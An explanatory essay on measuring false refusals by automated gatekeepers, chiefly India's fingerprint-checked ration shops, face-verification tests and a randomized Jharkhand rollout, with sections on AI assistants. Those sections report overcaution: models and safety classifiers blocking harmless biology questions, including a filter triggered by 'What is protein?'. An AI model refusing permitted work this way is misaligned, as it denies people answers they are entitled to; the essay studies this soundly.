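# Measuring Who Bears the Cost When Automated Gatekeepers Wrongly Refuse

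## Automated gatekeepers and the two errors they make

An automated gatekeeper, or gate, is a machine-run check that a person or request must pass to receive a benefit or service. Governments use gates to decide who collects subsidised food or a pension. AI companies use them to decide which questions an assistant will answer, and for whom. Any gate will sometimes turn away people who were entitled to pass. Economists have measured these refusals in welfare programmes for years, and researchers who test AI models have begun to do so more recently.

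Bonjh Hembrom, an 88-year-old farmer in the Indian state of Jharkhand, has a legal right to a monthly ration of cheap grain. As Anumeha Yadav reported for The Wire, an Indian news site, his son took him to the village ration shop, where he had to press his fingertips on a reader that compares them over the internet with prints in a central database. Age had worn his fingers smooth. Several attempts failed, and he went home without grain. The shop's dealer, Manoj Bopai, told Yadav that he sees several such failures a month, especially among village elders, and that he rubs sanitiser on their fingers and tries each one in turn. The backup is a one-time password sent to a mobile phone, but Hembrom has no phone.

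In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a self-described virologist in Taiwan reported asking whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus replicates in it. OpenAI's system blocked the answer with a warning that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access, the company's programme for vetted biologists. The virologist could not apply with a personal paid account, and the university has no institutional account.

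Both machines relied on a proxy. One used fingertip ridges to identify the cardholder, and the other used features of a text to estimate the harm an answer might do. Both people also found a backup route that required something they did not have. The stakes were much higher for Hembrom, who lost food, than for the virologist, who lost an answer and could try a competitor's model. The forum post is also weak evidence, since nobody has checked the account and people whose questions went through had no reason to post.

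### Two errors, two rates

An automated gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. It can turn away a person or request that it should have let through, which is a *false refusal*, or let through one that it should have turned away, which is a *false acceptance*. Welfare researchers call these exclusion error and inclusion error, respectively.

| | Should get through | Should not get through |
|---|---|---|
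| **Gate lets through** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Gate turns away** | False refusal | Correct refusal |

Each error has its own rate, and each rate uses one column of the table:

- False refusal rate = false refusals ÷ everyone who should get through
- False acceptance rate = false acceptances ÷ everyone who should not get through

The false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless questions that a filter blocks, is easy to confuse with the share of blocks that are mistakes. Suppose an AI assistant receives 10,000 questions, 9,900 of them harmless and 100 harmful, and a filter blocks 2% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones. It blocks 198 harmless questions and 90 harmful ones. A user has a 2% chance of having any one harmless question blocked, but a reviewer who checks the blocked questions will find that 69% of them were harmless.

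The term "false positive" is also confusing because it means opposite errors in different fields. AI companies use it when a filter flags harmless content, so their false positive is a false refusal. In fingerprint matching, a positive is a match, so a false positive lets an impostor in.

Both rates assume that someone has already decided who should get through. For grain, there is a list, and a household either holds a valid card or does not (whether the government listed the right households is a separate problem). For AI assistants, the right decision can depend on who is asking. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a test set of 542 biology prompts. SecureBio's experts wrote 249 that a model should refuse for everyone, 144 that it should always answer, and 149 that it should refuse for the general public but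 answer for verified researchers. The Taiwanese virologist's question may belong in the last group. If OpenAI restricts virology on purpose, the block was correct under the company's rule but a false refusal when judged by the harm the answer could do. Evaluators have to state which standard they are using before they count errors.

Why does a stricter check usually trade one error for the other? Fingerprint matching shows the mechanism most plainly. The software produces a score for how closely a scan resembles the stored print, and somebody has chosen the score that counts as a match. Genuine cardholders mostly score high and impostors mostly score low, but the two ranges overlap, because a worn or dirty finger pulls a genuine score down. Take 1,000 people at a reader, 900 of them genuine and 100 impostors, with invented results at three settings:

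| Score needed to pass | Genuine people refused | False refusal rate | Impostors accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 of 900 | 2% | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| 50 | 45 of 900 | 5% | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| 60 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 4 of 100 | 4% |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 stops ten more impostors and turns away 27 more genuine people, or 2.7 for each impostor. Raising it from 50 to 60 stops only six more impostors and turns away another 45 genuine people, or 7.5 for each impostor. The table alone is not enough to choose a threshold, because the choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The people who make that choice are rarely harmed by false refusals themselves.

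AI companies face the same choice. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. The company explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had accepted many false refusals because a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A journalist who tested the filter reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that even the question "What is protein?" set it off.

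This trade-off holds for a given check, but a better check can reduce both errors. A fingerprint system, for example, can be improved by cleaning the scanner or by adding an iris scan for people whose fingerprints have worn smooth. SecureBio ran its prompts on 52 AI models and found that the models best at refusing dangerous prompts answered somewhat fewer benign ones. But the benign prompts they wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous topics, which suggests that the models misclassified borderline prompts rather than being too cautious across the board. And when Google changed the safeguards on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model during the testing period, refusals of prompts that a model should decline rose by almost 30% without the model answering fewer benign ones. SecureBio calls the trade-off "real but bounded", and the Gemini result is good evidence that it is bounded. A company or ministry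 that defends its false refusals as unavoidable for security still has to show that it could not have built a more accurate check.

### What a fingerprint can and cannot stop

India's ration system gives about 800 million people, the poorest two-thirds of the population, a right to grain every month. The National Food Security Act of 2013 usually entitles each person to five kilograms, at one to three rupees a kilogram, though the central government has charged nothing since 2023. The grain passes through government depots to a local shop, where a dealer, often a private licensee, hands it to cardholders. The same grain sells for many times the ration price on the open market, so a dealer can profit by selling some of it there and recording it as handed over. Economists call the gap between the value a government hands out and the value beneficiaries receive *leakage*.

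Before 2016 a household could prove its claim with a paper ration card. Anyone holding the card could use it, and the dealer kept the books, so a card in the name of a dead or invented person could draw grain for years. The fingerprint check was meant to close that hole. It relies on Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which ties each of some 1.4 billion residents to a record of their fingerprints, irises and photograph. A purchase now goes roughly like this:

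1. Beforehand, the household links a member's Aadhaar number to its ration card, a step that officials call *seeding*.
2. At the shop, the member presses a finger on the dealer's reader.
3. The reader sends the scan over the internet to a central server, where software compares it with the print on record.
4. If the two match, the dealer records the sale and hands over the grain. If they do not, the member tries again, tries another finger, or looks for a backup route.

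The fingerprint check is thus several checks in a row. A household can fail because nobody completed the seeding, because the shop has no signal, because the only member able to walk to the shop has worn fingers, or because the stored print was poor. The customer often cannot tell which problem caused the failure. According to The Wire, the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, gives no reason when a match fails and treats its matching software as proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine how it tests its error rates.

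The fingerprint check can stop *identity fraud*, in which someone draws grain in the name of a person who is dead, absent or made up, because a dealer who holds a dead person's card cannot supply the matching fingerprint. It cannot stop *quantity fraud*, in which the dealer gives a genuine cardholder less than the full ration. Suppose a family of four is entitled to 20 kilograms. The mother's fingerprint matches, and the dealer enters 20 kilograms in the machine but weighs out only 17. The check has correctly confirmed who she is, but it does not measure how much grain she receives. Nor does it establish whether a household is poor enough to qualify for its card.

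The benefit of a fingerprint check depends on how dealers were stealing before it was introduced. It could save a great deal of grain if they mostly invented customers, but if they mostly short-changed real ones, it stops little theft and adds false refusals. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell after India tightened its identity requirements, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

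### Three gates in front of an AI assistant

A question to an AI assistant may have to pass three separate checks, and a user who gets no answer may not know which one blocked it.

One gatekeeper is the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. It writes a refusal much as it would write any other reply. AI systems vary widely in how readily they refuse. In SecureBio's tests, the least cautious model refused under 10% of the dangerous prompts and the most cautious refused almost all of them, though some refusals came from filters around a model rather than from the model itself. Testers call false refusals *over-refusal*, usually meaning refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

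A *safety classifier* is a separate, usually smaller AI system that screens requests to the model or its answers. It can block an exchange that the model itself would have handled. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers on the company's current Fable models run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including attached files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Most blocked requests then go to a less capable model, which is called *model fallback*, and a notice tells the user about the switch. The weaker model has its own safety systems and may block the request again. Fallback makes a false refusal milder but harder to count, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

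In the remaining check, the company decides how strict the other safeguards should be according to who is asking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. When Mythos 5.1 was released, only a set of US organisations had access. OpenAI reserves its own life-science programme for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. It concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

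The ration shop has only this last kind of gate, since everyone there wants the same grain and the machine only checks identity. In AI, the identity check is also the backup route for people a classifier has wrongly stopped, and it too can wrongly refuse people. Suppose a classifier blocks 10% of biologists' harmless questions, verified biologists skip the classifier, and half of all biologists work somewhere that qualifies for verification. If both halves ask the same number of harmless questions, the overall false refusal rate is 5%. But the rate is zero for biologists at qualifying institutions and still 10% for the rest, including the Taiwanese virologist.

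### What an average error rate leaves out

To judge a gate, one needs to know who it refuses, how often it refuses the same people, and what they lose, none of which an average error rate measures.

If 1,000 households each visit a ration shop once a month and the false refusal rate is 2%, there will be 20 false refusals a month, or 240 a year. If the failures are random, about 785 households will miss no rations that year, about 192 will miss one, and about 23 will miss two or more. But if the failures come from worn fingers, the same 20 households may miss all twelve. The rate is 2% in both cases, but a typical affected family in the first eats less for a month, while the 20 families in the second have in effect lost their place in the programme.

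The reports from India look more like the second village. Fingerprints wear down with age and manual work, and they are still worn when the next ration is due. But The Wire reports that the authority that runs Aadhaar publishes no breakdown of authentication requests by age, so outsiders cannot work out how much more often authentication fails for old people than for young people.

The losses also go beyond the missed grain. Updating a fingerprint record costs 100 rupees at an enrolment centre, or 700 at home for people who cannot walk there. Sukra Oram, an 83-year-old woman in the neighbouring state of Odisha, could no longer lay her fingers flat on a scanner because they had bent with age. Her pension was 1,200 rupees a month, so a home visit would have taken more than half of one payment. She tried to enrol again. For the last 16 months of her life, she received neither her rations nor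 her pension. In a table of error rates, each of her failed scans would count the same as a young man's one-off failure.

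## Choosing what to count and how to compare groups

An evaluator could count Sukra Oram's last 16 months as multiple failed scans, as 16 lost months of rations, or as one excluded person. If she had stopped going to the shop, the machine's logs would have had no failed scans to count for her from then on. The error rates of two gatekeepers are comparable only if they use the same unit and denominator, and published figures often don't state one of them clearly.

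### Attempt, transaction, month or person

An *attempt* is one press of a finger, and a *transaction* is one visit to the fingerprint reader, which may include several attempts. Engineers have separate terms for the two error rates. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "false non-match rate" for single comparisons and reserves "false reject rate" for transactions.

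The choice of what to count can change the result more than tenfold. Suppose 1,000 households visit a ration shop in a month. The fingerprint reader accepts 900 of them on the first press, 60 on the second and 20 on the third. The other 20 go home after three failures, but 12 of them come back later in the month and pass at once.

| Unit | Failures | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 160 | 1,152 | 13.9% |
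| Transaction | 20 | 1,012 | 2.0% |
| Household-month | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Household-year | 8 to 92 | 1,000 | 0.8% to 9.2% |

The last row is a range because one month's data cannot show whether the same eight households will fail every month (0.8%) or a different eight, drawn at random, will fail each month (9.2%).

For a monthly ration, the household-month is the best basic unit because it matches the legal entitlement. The attempt rate is more useful to the people who maintain the readers. But the monthly figure doesn't count a failure when a household gets its grain on a second trip, even though that household may have lost a day's wages. In 2018, the chief of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, said the agency similarly treats an authentication as successful even if it took several attempts on the same day, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar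 authentication rate falls to 88 percent*.

The failure rate also depends on how many fingers are scanned. In 2012 UIDAI published a controlled test on about 50,000 people. According to The Statesman, UIDAI reported 96.5% accuracy with one best finger and 99.3% with two, with up to three attempts. The failure rate was therefore 3.5% with one finger and 0.7% with two, a fivefold difference for the same people and technology. A ministry that quotes the lower figure should check that its shops scan two fingers.

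Retries help less than simple arithmetic suggests. In the invented shop, 10% of households fail on the first press. If each press were independent, one household in 1,000 would fail three times in a row, but 20 in 1,000 do, because whatever spoiled the first scan usually spoils the next. Shop staff can make this worse. UIDAI complained in *Circular No 09 of 2020* (2020) that some operators insist on the thumb and scan it again when it fails, although any of the ten fingers would do.

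Evaluators of AI assistants must also choose a unit. If a user rewords a blocked question twice and then gets an answer, an evaluator can count two refusals in three prompts or no refusals in one task.

### Everyone entitled, or only those who tried

A gate's log records only the people who reached it. The denominator of the false refusal rate, as defined earlier, is everyone who should get through, which can be a considerably larger group.

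UIDAI's own accuracy figures show how much it can matter who is left out of the denominator. Its slides give a false reject rate below 2.5% with one best finger and below 1% with two, but only "for 98.2% of population". If the other 1.8% have fingerprints that no reader can use, the rate for the whole population could be as high as 4.3% with one finger (1.8% plus 2.5% of the remaining 98.2%) and 2.8% with two, nearly triple the 1% limit in the slides. The 1.8% figure may also be too low for some groups. The Statesman quotes a much older warning that up to 15% of people in India could fail to enrol because so many do manual labour.

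An evaluator who relies on logs will also miss households that failed before the first scan. Here is what might happen to 1,000 entitled households in one month, again with invented numbers:

| What happened | Households | What the matching server's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had linked an Aadhaar number to the card | 30 | Nothing |
| Gave up coming after earlier failures | 20 | Nothing |
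| Came, but the reader had no connection | 10 | Nothing |
| Fingerprints did not match | 24 | Failure |
| Passed the check, but the shop had run out of grain | 16 | Success |
| Received grain | 900 | Success |

The log shows 24 failures among 940 households, or 2.6%, but the gate stopped 84 of the 1,000 households, or 8.4%, and 100 went without grain. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. An official evaluating the matching software needs the 2.6% figure, while one studying how the fingerprint requirement affects the poor needs the 8.4% figure.

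To get the second figure, the evaluator has to start from the list of entitled households and find them, including the ones who never come to the shop. Some households skip a month because they are travelling or prefer to buy better rice, and counting them as refused would overstate the harm. Interviewers can ask why a household did not collect, but a comparison with similar shops that have no fingerprint check is more reliable, since people skip months for ordinary reasons there too.

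### Why the household was refused

The causes in the table need different remedies. An office can link an Aadhaar number, a network engineer can fix a dead connection, and a person with a worn fingerprint needs to use another finger or another kind of check. Empty shelves are a supply problem that would exist without any gate, so an evaluator should record them but not count them as false refusals.

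The best-documented breakdown comes from the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*, Singh and Chhatre (2019) analysed the logs of the state's ration shops for 1 to 16 December 2017. Authentication was attempted for 3.77 million ration cards and failed for 94,030 (2.5%). About 92% of the failures were biometric mismatches. The rest had causes such as an invalid Aadhaar number or missing biometric data in the central database.

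Singh and Chhatre list only causes that the central system can detect after a request reaches it, so the 92% figure for mismatches does not apply to all exclusion. A shop with no signal sends no request, and neither does a family that has stopped trying. In the invented example above, mismatches account for every failure in the log but for only 24 of the 84 households that the gate stopped.

Even "mismatch" covers several problems. The finger may be badly placed or dirty, the glass may be dirty, or the skin may be worn. Singh and Chhatre found that UIDAI's error messages did not distinguish between these problems. UIDAI's circular adds that the stored print may have been poor since enrolment, in which case cleaning will not help.

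The causes of refusal also come in sequence. A household with no linked Aadhaar number never reaches the scan, so nobody knows whether its fingerprints would match. If officials link all 30 of the unlinked cards in the table, some of those households will fail at the next step, so an evaluator who credits the repair with 30 fewer refusals will overestimate its effect.

### Scattered and persistent refusals

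As the earlier example of 20 households missing every ration showed, gates with the same refusal rate can do very different harm. Take two gates that each refuse 2.4% of household-months. If one refuses at random, a household's chance of losing at least one month in a year is 1 − 0.976¹², or about 25%. If the other always refuses the same households, only 2.4% lose any rations, but they lose all twelve. For 1,000 households, a year looks like this:

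| Months lost in the year | Random refusals | Same households every time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 747 | 976 |
| One | 220 | 0 |
| Two | 30 | 0 |
| Three to eleven | 3 | 0 |
| All twelve | 0 | 24 |

Both gates cause 288 refusals. A second visit would get most refused households through the random gate. It would not help the 24 households refused at the other gate, who need a different kind of check or an exemption. Biometric engineers call people whom a system persistently fails to recognise *goats*, and people it recognises easily *sheep*.

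In India, the likely goats are well known. The government acknowledged in a reply to Parliament that senior citizens and manual labourers often have trouble with fingerprint checks, and recommended face authentication for them. MicroSave's *Unlocking face authentication playbook* (2024), written for UIDAI, notes that dust, moisture, manual labour and old age can raise the number of attempts a person needs. Iris scans avoid the problem of worn skin, but MicroSave puts their accuracy at only 81%. Some people may be goats only because of how the shop scans them. If the operator tries the thumb every month, a woman with a worn thumb will fail every month even if her ring finger would pass. Singh and Chhatre proposed compulsory *best finger detection*, a test to find which of a person's fingers scans most reliably.

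An evaluator needs records that follow each card over time to tell persistent refusals from scattered ones. The simplest statistic is the repeat rate, the share of this month's refused households that were also refused last month. It would be 2.4% at the random gate above and 100% at the other gate.

Andhra Pradesh's logs allow a rough version of this test. Singh and Chhatre found that 5,264 cards failed in both November and December 2017, which is 5.6% of the December failures. If failures were random and the November rate was also 2.5%, about 2,350 cards would have failed twice. The actual number was more than double that, so some failures persisted, but most cards that failed in December had not failed in November. In a simple model where some cards always fail and the rest fail at random, about 3,000 cards would be permanent failures, or about 3% of the December failures.

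That is much closer to the random gate than the stories of Hembrom and Oram would suggest. But the logs may understate persistence, because a household that failed in November and gave up would not appear in December, and the December data cover only 16 days. A ration card also usually covers several people, so a family can send a son whose fingerprints the scanner can read. An old widow living alone has no one else to send, so she may be refused repeatedly even in a state where most refusals are scattered. The logs also count failed cards, and some of those households may still have received grain because the dealer used a backup route.

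### Four ways to compare groups

Now suppose an evaluator has settled on the household-month, started from the full list of entitled households, and sorted the results by the age of the person who collects the grain:

| Age of collector | Households | False refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| 40 to 59 | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 60 and over | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |

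Four measures can summarise the inequality:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Group's rate − comparison group's rate | 6% − 1% = 5 percentage points |
| Ratio | Group's rate ÷ comparison group's rate | 6% ÷ 1% = 6 |
| Burden share | Group's false refusals ÷ all false refusals | 12 ÷ 24 = 50%, against 20% of households |
| Gini-type index | Average gap between pairs of groups ÷ (2 × average group rate) | 3.33 ÷ (2 × 3) = 0.56 |

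The Gini-type index applies a formula that economists use to measure income inequality. The three gaps between pairs of groups are 1, 4 and 5 points, which average 3.33, and the three rates average 3%. An index of 0 means every group has the same rate, and 1 means a single group bears all the errors. NIST also reports the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, which is 2.6 here. According to NIST, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, an international standard on biometric testing, requires both measures.

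The *difference* doesn't show how high the rates are. Gaps of 1% to 6% and 41% to 46% are both five points, though the first suggests that something specific is going wrong for older people and the second that the gate works badly for everyone. But the difference can be converted directly into a number of people. If the gate worked as well for the over-60s as for the under-40s, ten fewer of these 200 households would go without grain each month.

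The *ratio* doesn't show how common refusals are. Rates of 0.01% and 0.06% also give a ratio of six, although hardly anyone is refused. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. People over 60 are six times as likely as the young to be refused (6% against 1%), but 95% as likely to be accepted (94% against 99%). Both figures are accurate and come from the same table, so a vendor could publish one and a campaigner the other.

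A group's *burden share* can be large just because the group is large. When NIST broke down the false positives in a test of iris recognition, it warned that most would probably come from white men because they made up 68.5% of the test data. Similarly, in Andhra Pradesh, East Godavari had more failures than any other district (14,307, or 15% of the state's total), but the highest failure rates were in YSR Kadapa (5.2%) and Vizianagaram (5.1%). A burden share therefore needs the group's population share beside it. A group's burden share can also rise when nobody is worse off. If engineers eliminated every false refusal among people under 60, the older group's share would rise from 50% to 100%, even though its members would be wrongly refused as often as before.

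The Gini-type index is useful for ranking dozens of products, but it doesn't show which groups have the higher error rates. If the youngest and oldest groups swapped rates, the index would still be 0.56. It also gives each group equal weight, however small. Some other indices combine both kinds of error into one score. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, for example, combines gaps in false non-matches with gaps in false matches, so an evaluator who wants to know which groups are harmed by false refusals should not rely on it alone.

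The safest practice is to publish the table of counts, since readers can calculate any of the measures from it. Rates for small groups also need a margin of error. Twelve refusals among 200 households are compatible with an underlying rate of about 3% to 10%, so an evaluator should work out how large a sample the smallest group needs before collecting data.

Two groups can be wrongly refused at the same rate and still suffer unequal losses. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 2.4% of both urban and rural households each month, and its backup is a one-time password. If the password works for 90% of the refused urban households but only 25% of the rural ones, where fewer people have phones, then 0.24% of urban households and 1.8% of rural ones end up without grain. Rural households are 7.5 times as likely to go without, even though the gate's error rates are identical. The same loss also does more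 harm to a family with no savings, and more still if it happens to the same family every month.

### A test of face checks on 4,000 people

Few welfare programs publish their automated gatekeepers' errors by group, so the best evidence on biometric differences comes from tests with volunteers or stored photographs. Most of it concerns faces. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the federal login service Login.gov, commissioned one of the most realistic tests. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports its results for 3,991 people and five commercial products.

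Participants photographed their identity card and took a selfie with their own phone, wherever they chose. They did this for all five products in random order and did not learn whether they had passed. A refusal could come from any part of the process, including the photo capture, the document check, the face match or the test that the selfie showed a live person. Researchers call this kind of test a *scenario evaluation*. It is closer to real use than a *technology evaluation*, which runs only the matching software on a set of existing images.

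Fatima and colleagues then had to decide which group differences were more than chance. They resampled their participants 1,000 times and recorded the largest shift in any group's error rate each time. From those shifts they derived a single margin for each anonymous vendor's product. Using the largest shift matters because they were comparing 13 overlapping groups by race, gender, age and skin tone. Testing 13 independent groups one at a time, at the usual 5% level, would give about a 49% chance of at least one false alarm. They called a product inequitable if any group fell outside the margin.

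| Product | False refusal rate | Range allowed for chance | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black people and people with darker skin, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

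Equality between groups is not enough to recommend a gate. Hedgehog rejected more than half of all genuine applicants, yet no group fell outside its range.

A result of "None" is also weaker evidence than it looks. Badger's range is so wide that it could have refused one group at 7% and another at 22% and still passed. Fatima and colleagues point out that only 576 participants were in the darkest skin-tone category, and that this category also came close to the upper limit for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger. Counting Dingo, four of the five products had a high or nearly excessive refusal rate for the same people. This is not proof of a problem, since the same participants tested every product, but those three results don't assure a buyer that the products treat all groups fairly.

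The true error rates may be higher, because the researchers excluded people who abandoned the study midway and acknowledge that those people may have been less comfortable with the technology. The ration shops presented the same denominator problem. The overall rates are also not estimates for the US population. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* explains that the agency sought equal representation of five racial and ethnic groups, regardless of their real sizes. This makes comparisons between groups more precise but makes the overall average less representative.

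The study also did not report how many impostors each product let through, so Marmot's lower refusal rate might reflect better software or a more lenient threshold. Fatima and colleagues argue that even a 10% error rate may be tolerable, because the alternatives may be an inconvenient trip to an office or a less secure check of names and birth dates. Whether a 10% rate is tolerable depends on how easily the people refused can get to the office.

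GSA planned to examine which step caused most refusals and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that, according to a spokesperson, these results were preliminary and a final report covering every step was expected in 2025. The breakdown matters because a gap caused by cheap cameras needs a different remedy from one caused by the face-matching software.

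### What NIST's larger tests add

NIST runs technology evaluations on a far larger scale. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, and NIST has tested new algorithms ever since. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, covers one-to-one matching, the kind a ration shop would use. To measure false refusals, it compares medium-quality airport entry photos with good reference portraits, at a threshold that lets through about one impostor in 100,000. It lists the best and worst rates by region of birth, along with the ratio and the Gini coefficient.

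NIST traces much of the difference in false refusals to photography. An underexposed picture of a dark-skinned person, or an overexposed one of a fair-skinned person, loses detail the software needs. A camera fixed at one height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. Better lighting and an adjustable stand could therefore narrow the gap without changing the algorithm. Because the cameras at a new site may be worse, NIST's rates may not apply there.

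NIST's 2025 overview concludes that leading algorithms are very accurate, but that group differences are much larger in false matches than in false refusals, and that the differences in false matches occur even with good photographs. NIST's newest demographic test covers *one-to-many* search, in which software looks for a face in a database. NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people with 858,098 images, sorted into eight groups by sex and region of birth. One algorithm wrongly matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, while with another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match but explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap.

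At a ration shop, a false match lets an impostor through, but at a gate that searches for banned people, it can turn away someone who should be admitted. NIST gives the example of a sports fan whom staff throw out after a camera confuses the fan with someone on a watchlist. An evaluator has to work out which technical error causes false refusals at a given gate before reading any of these tables.

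NIST advises operators to set the threshold so that false matches stay rare even in the group where they are most common. At a one-to-one gate, however, a higher threshold will also cause more false refusals, mostly among people whose genuine scores are already low.

Age deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by the scientist who leads NIST's face tests, lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury as the main remaining sources of error. In one test, Grother ran 3.8 million searches, balanced by sex, age and years since enrolment, against a database of 1.6 million. A Clearview AI algorithm failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It was most accurate for people who had enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and other algorithms did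 much better. An evaluator who sorted these people only by their current age would see a problem with adults in their early twenties. The photograph's age is a more useful variable, because an agency can take a new photograph.

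## Randomizing the gate: the ration-shop experiment in Jharkhand

In early 2017 many ration shops in Jharkhand had no fingerprint readers yet, and 15% of the beneficiaries in those areas received nothing in a typical month. A few of these beneficiaries existed only on paper, but most were real people who told interviewers that they had been unable to collect their grain. An evaluator who visited only shops with readers and counted the families without grain would have blamed the readers for all of them. Measuring how many refusals the readers added requires an estimate of how many families would have gone without grain if the readers had never been installed.

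Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that number with a randomized experiment. The state government was about to put readers in all its ration shops, and it agreed to choose at random which areas would get them first. The areas still waiting for readers served as the control group.

### A rollout in random order

Jharkhand has 24 districts. The researchers left out one where the readers had already arrived and six where the state was changing its kerosene subsidy. The other 17 had 15.1 million beneficiaries in 3.3 million households. The researchers drew ten of these districts at random so that the results would represent all 17. They then randomized 132 sub-districts, or *blocks*, within those ten, with an average of 73 ration shops and 96,000 people per block. They assigned 87 blocks to get readers from August 2016 (the early blocks) and 45 to wait until April or May 2017 (the late blocks).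 The groups are unequal because the government wanted to hold back as few blocks as possible.

The experiment randomized whole blocks, although randomizing shops would have given many more units, partly because installing a reader in one shop can affect people who never use it. If dealers had less stolen grain to sell on the open market, for example, grain would become more expensive for everyone nearby, including customers of shops without readers. A comparison of neighbouring shops would miss that effect. But randomizing blocks lowers precision. The researchers surveyed three shops in each block and about ten households per shop, and a late delivery or a flooded road can affect all thirty or so households at once. The panel of 3,840 households therefore provides less information than 3,840 unrelated households would.

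Random assignment seems to have produced similar groups. Of the 12 block characteristics the researchers compared, one differed at the 10% significance level, which is about what chance would produce.

In the early blocks, the dealer had to pick the customer from an on-screen list of family members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the ration card before each scan. If a family had not linked anyone's number, the list was empty and the family could not attempt a scan. A customer whose scan failed three times could ask for a one-time password, but the state provided no manual override.

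The password was a weak backup because rural Jharkhand had only 40 phone connections per 100 people in 2017, the fewest of India's 19 major states. The readers also put at risk an older, informal backup. The researchers heard that, under the paper system, neighbours and friends often collected a family's grain.

About 81% of shops had a machine that checked fingerprints over the internet. Another 15%, in places with poor connections, had one that stored the scan for later and could not reject a bad match on the spot. The remaining 4% had one that switched between the two modes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the mix of machines Jharkhand used, and a state that required a live match in every shop might get a different result.

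### Matching deliveries to receipts

Leakage is the difference between what was delivered to the shops and what households received. A government computing agency supplied its monthly records of deliveries to every shop. To measure receipts, the researchers asked households what they had received and what they had paid, then subtracted the payment from the value of the goods.

An invented example shows why one source is not enough. Suppose the state normally sends each household grain worth 100 rupees, and 80 rupees' worth arrives. After a reform, it sends only 80 rupees' worth.

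| | Before | After, if the reform stopped fraud | After, if the reform shut out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the state sends | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Value households receive | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Leakage | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A finance ministry that looks only at its own spending will report the same 20-rupee saving in both cases. An interviewer who talks only to households will notice the harm in the last column but won't know whether the state saved anything. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply to critics, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar argued that both mistakes are common in India, where officials rely on spending data and field researchers rely on surveys.

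The machines' transaction records would have been cheaper to use than interviews, but they contain whatever quantity the dealer typed in. In the later phase of the study, the researchers found that beneficiaries had signed by fingerprint for more grain than they received.

Muralidharan and colleagues also filed their analysis plan for this phase on 14 April 2017, before they received the first follow-up survey. AEA RCT Registry's *Evaluation of the Impact of the Introduction of Electronic Point of Sale* (2017) lists three primary outcomes: the value delivered to eligible beneficiaries, the cost of delivering it, and leakage. Filing such a plan makes it harder to try dozens of outcomes and report only the striking ones. A later registry update gives the original sample as 3,960 households, reports that dropout was unrelated to treatment, and links to public data and code, so anyone can rerun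 the analysis.

### Comparing blocks as assigned

Some shops did not follow their lottery assignment. In the follow-up survey, 91% of households in the early blocks and 6% in the late blocks said their shop was using a reader. Of the 31 late-block households that reported a reader, 24 lived in a single block that had started ahead of schedule.

The researchers compared all early blocks with all late blocks, including the shops that had not followed the plan. The result is an *intent-to-treat effect*, the average difference between places assigned to a gate and places assigned to go without it. Comparing shops by whether they actually used readers would undo the randomization, because the shops that failed to start on time may have been the most remote or the worst run, and their customers may have had more trouble getting grain for those reasons.

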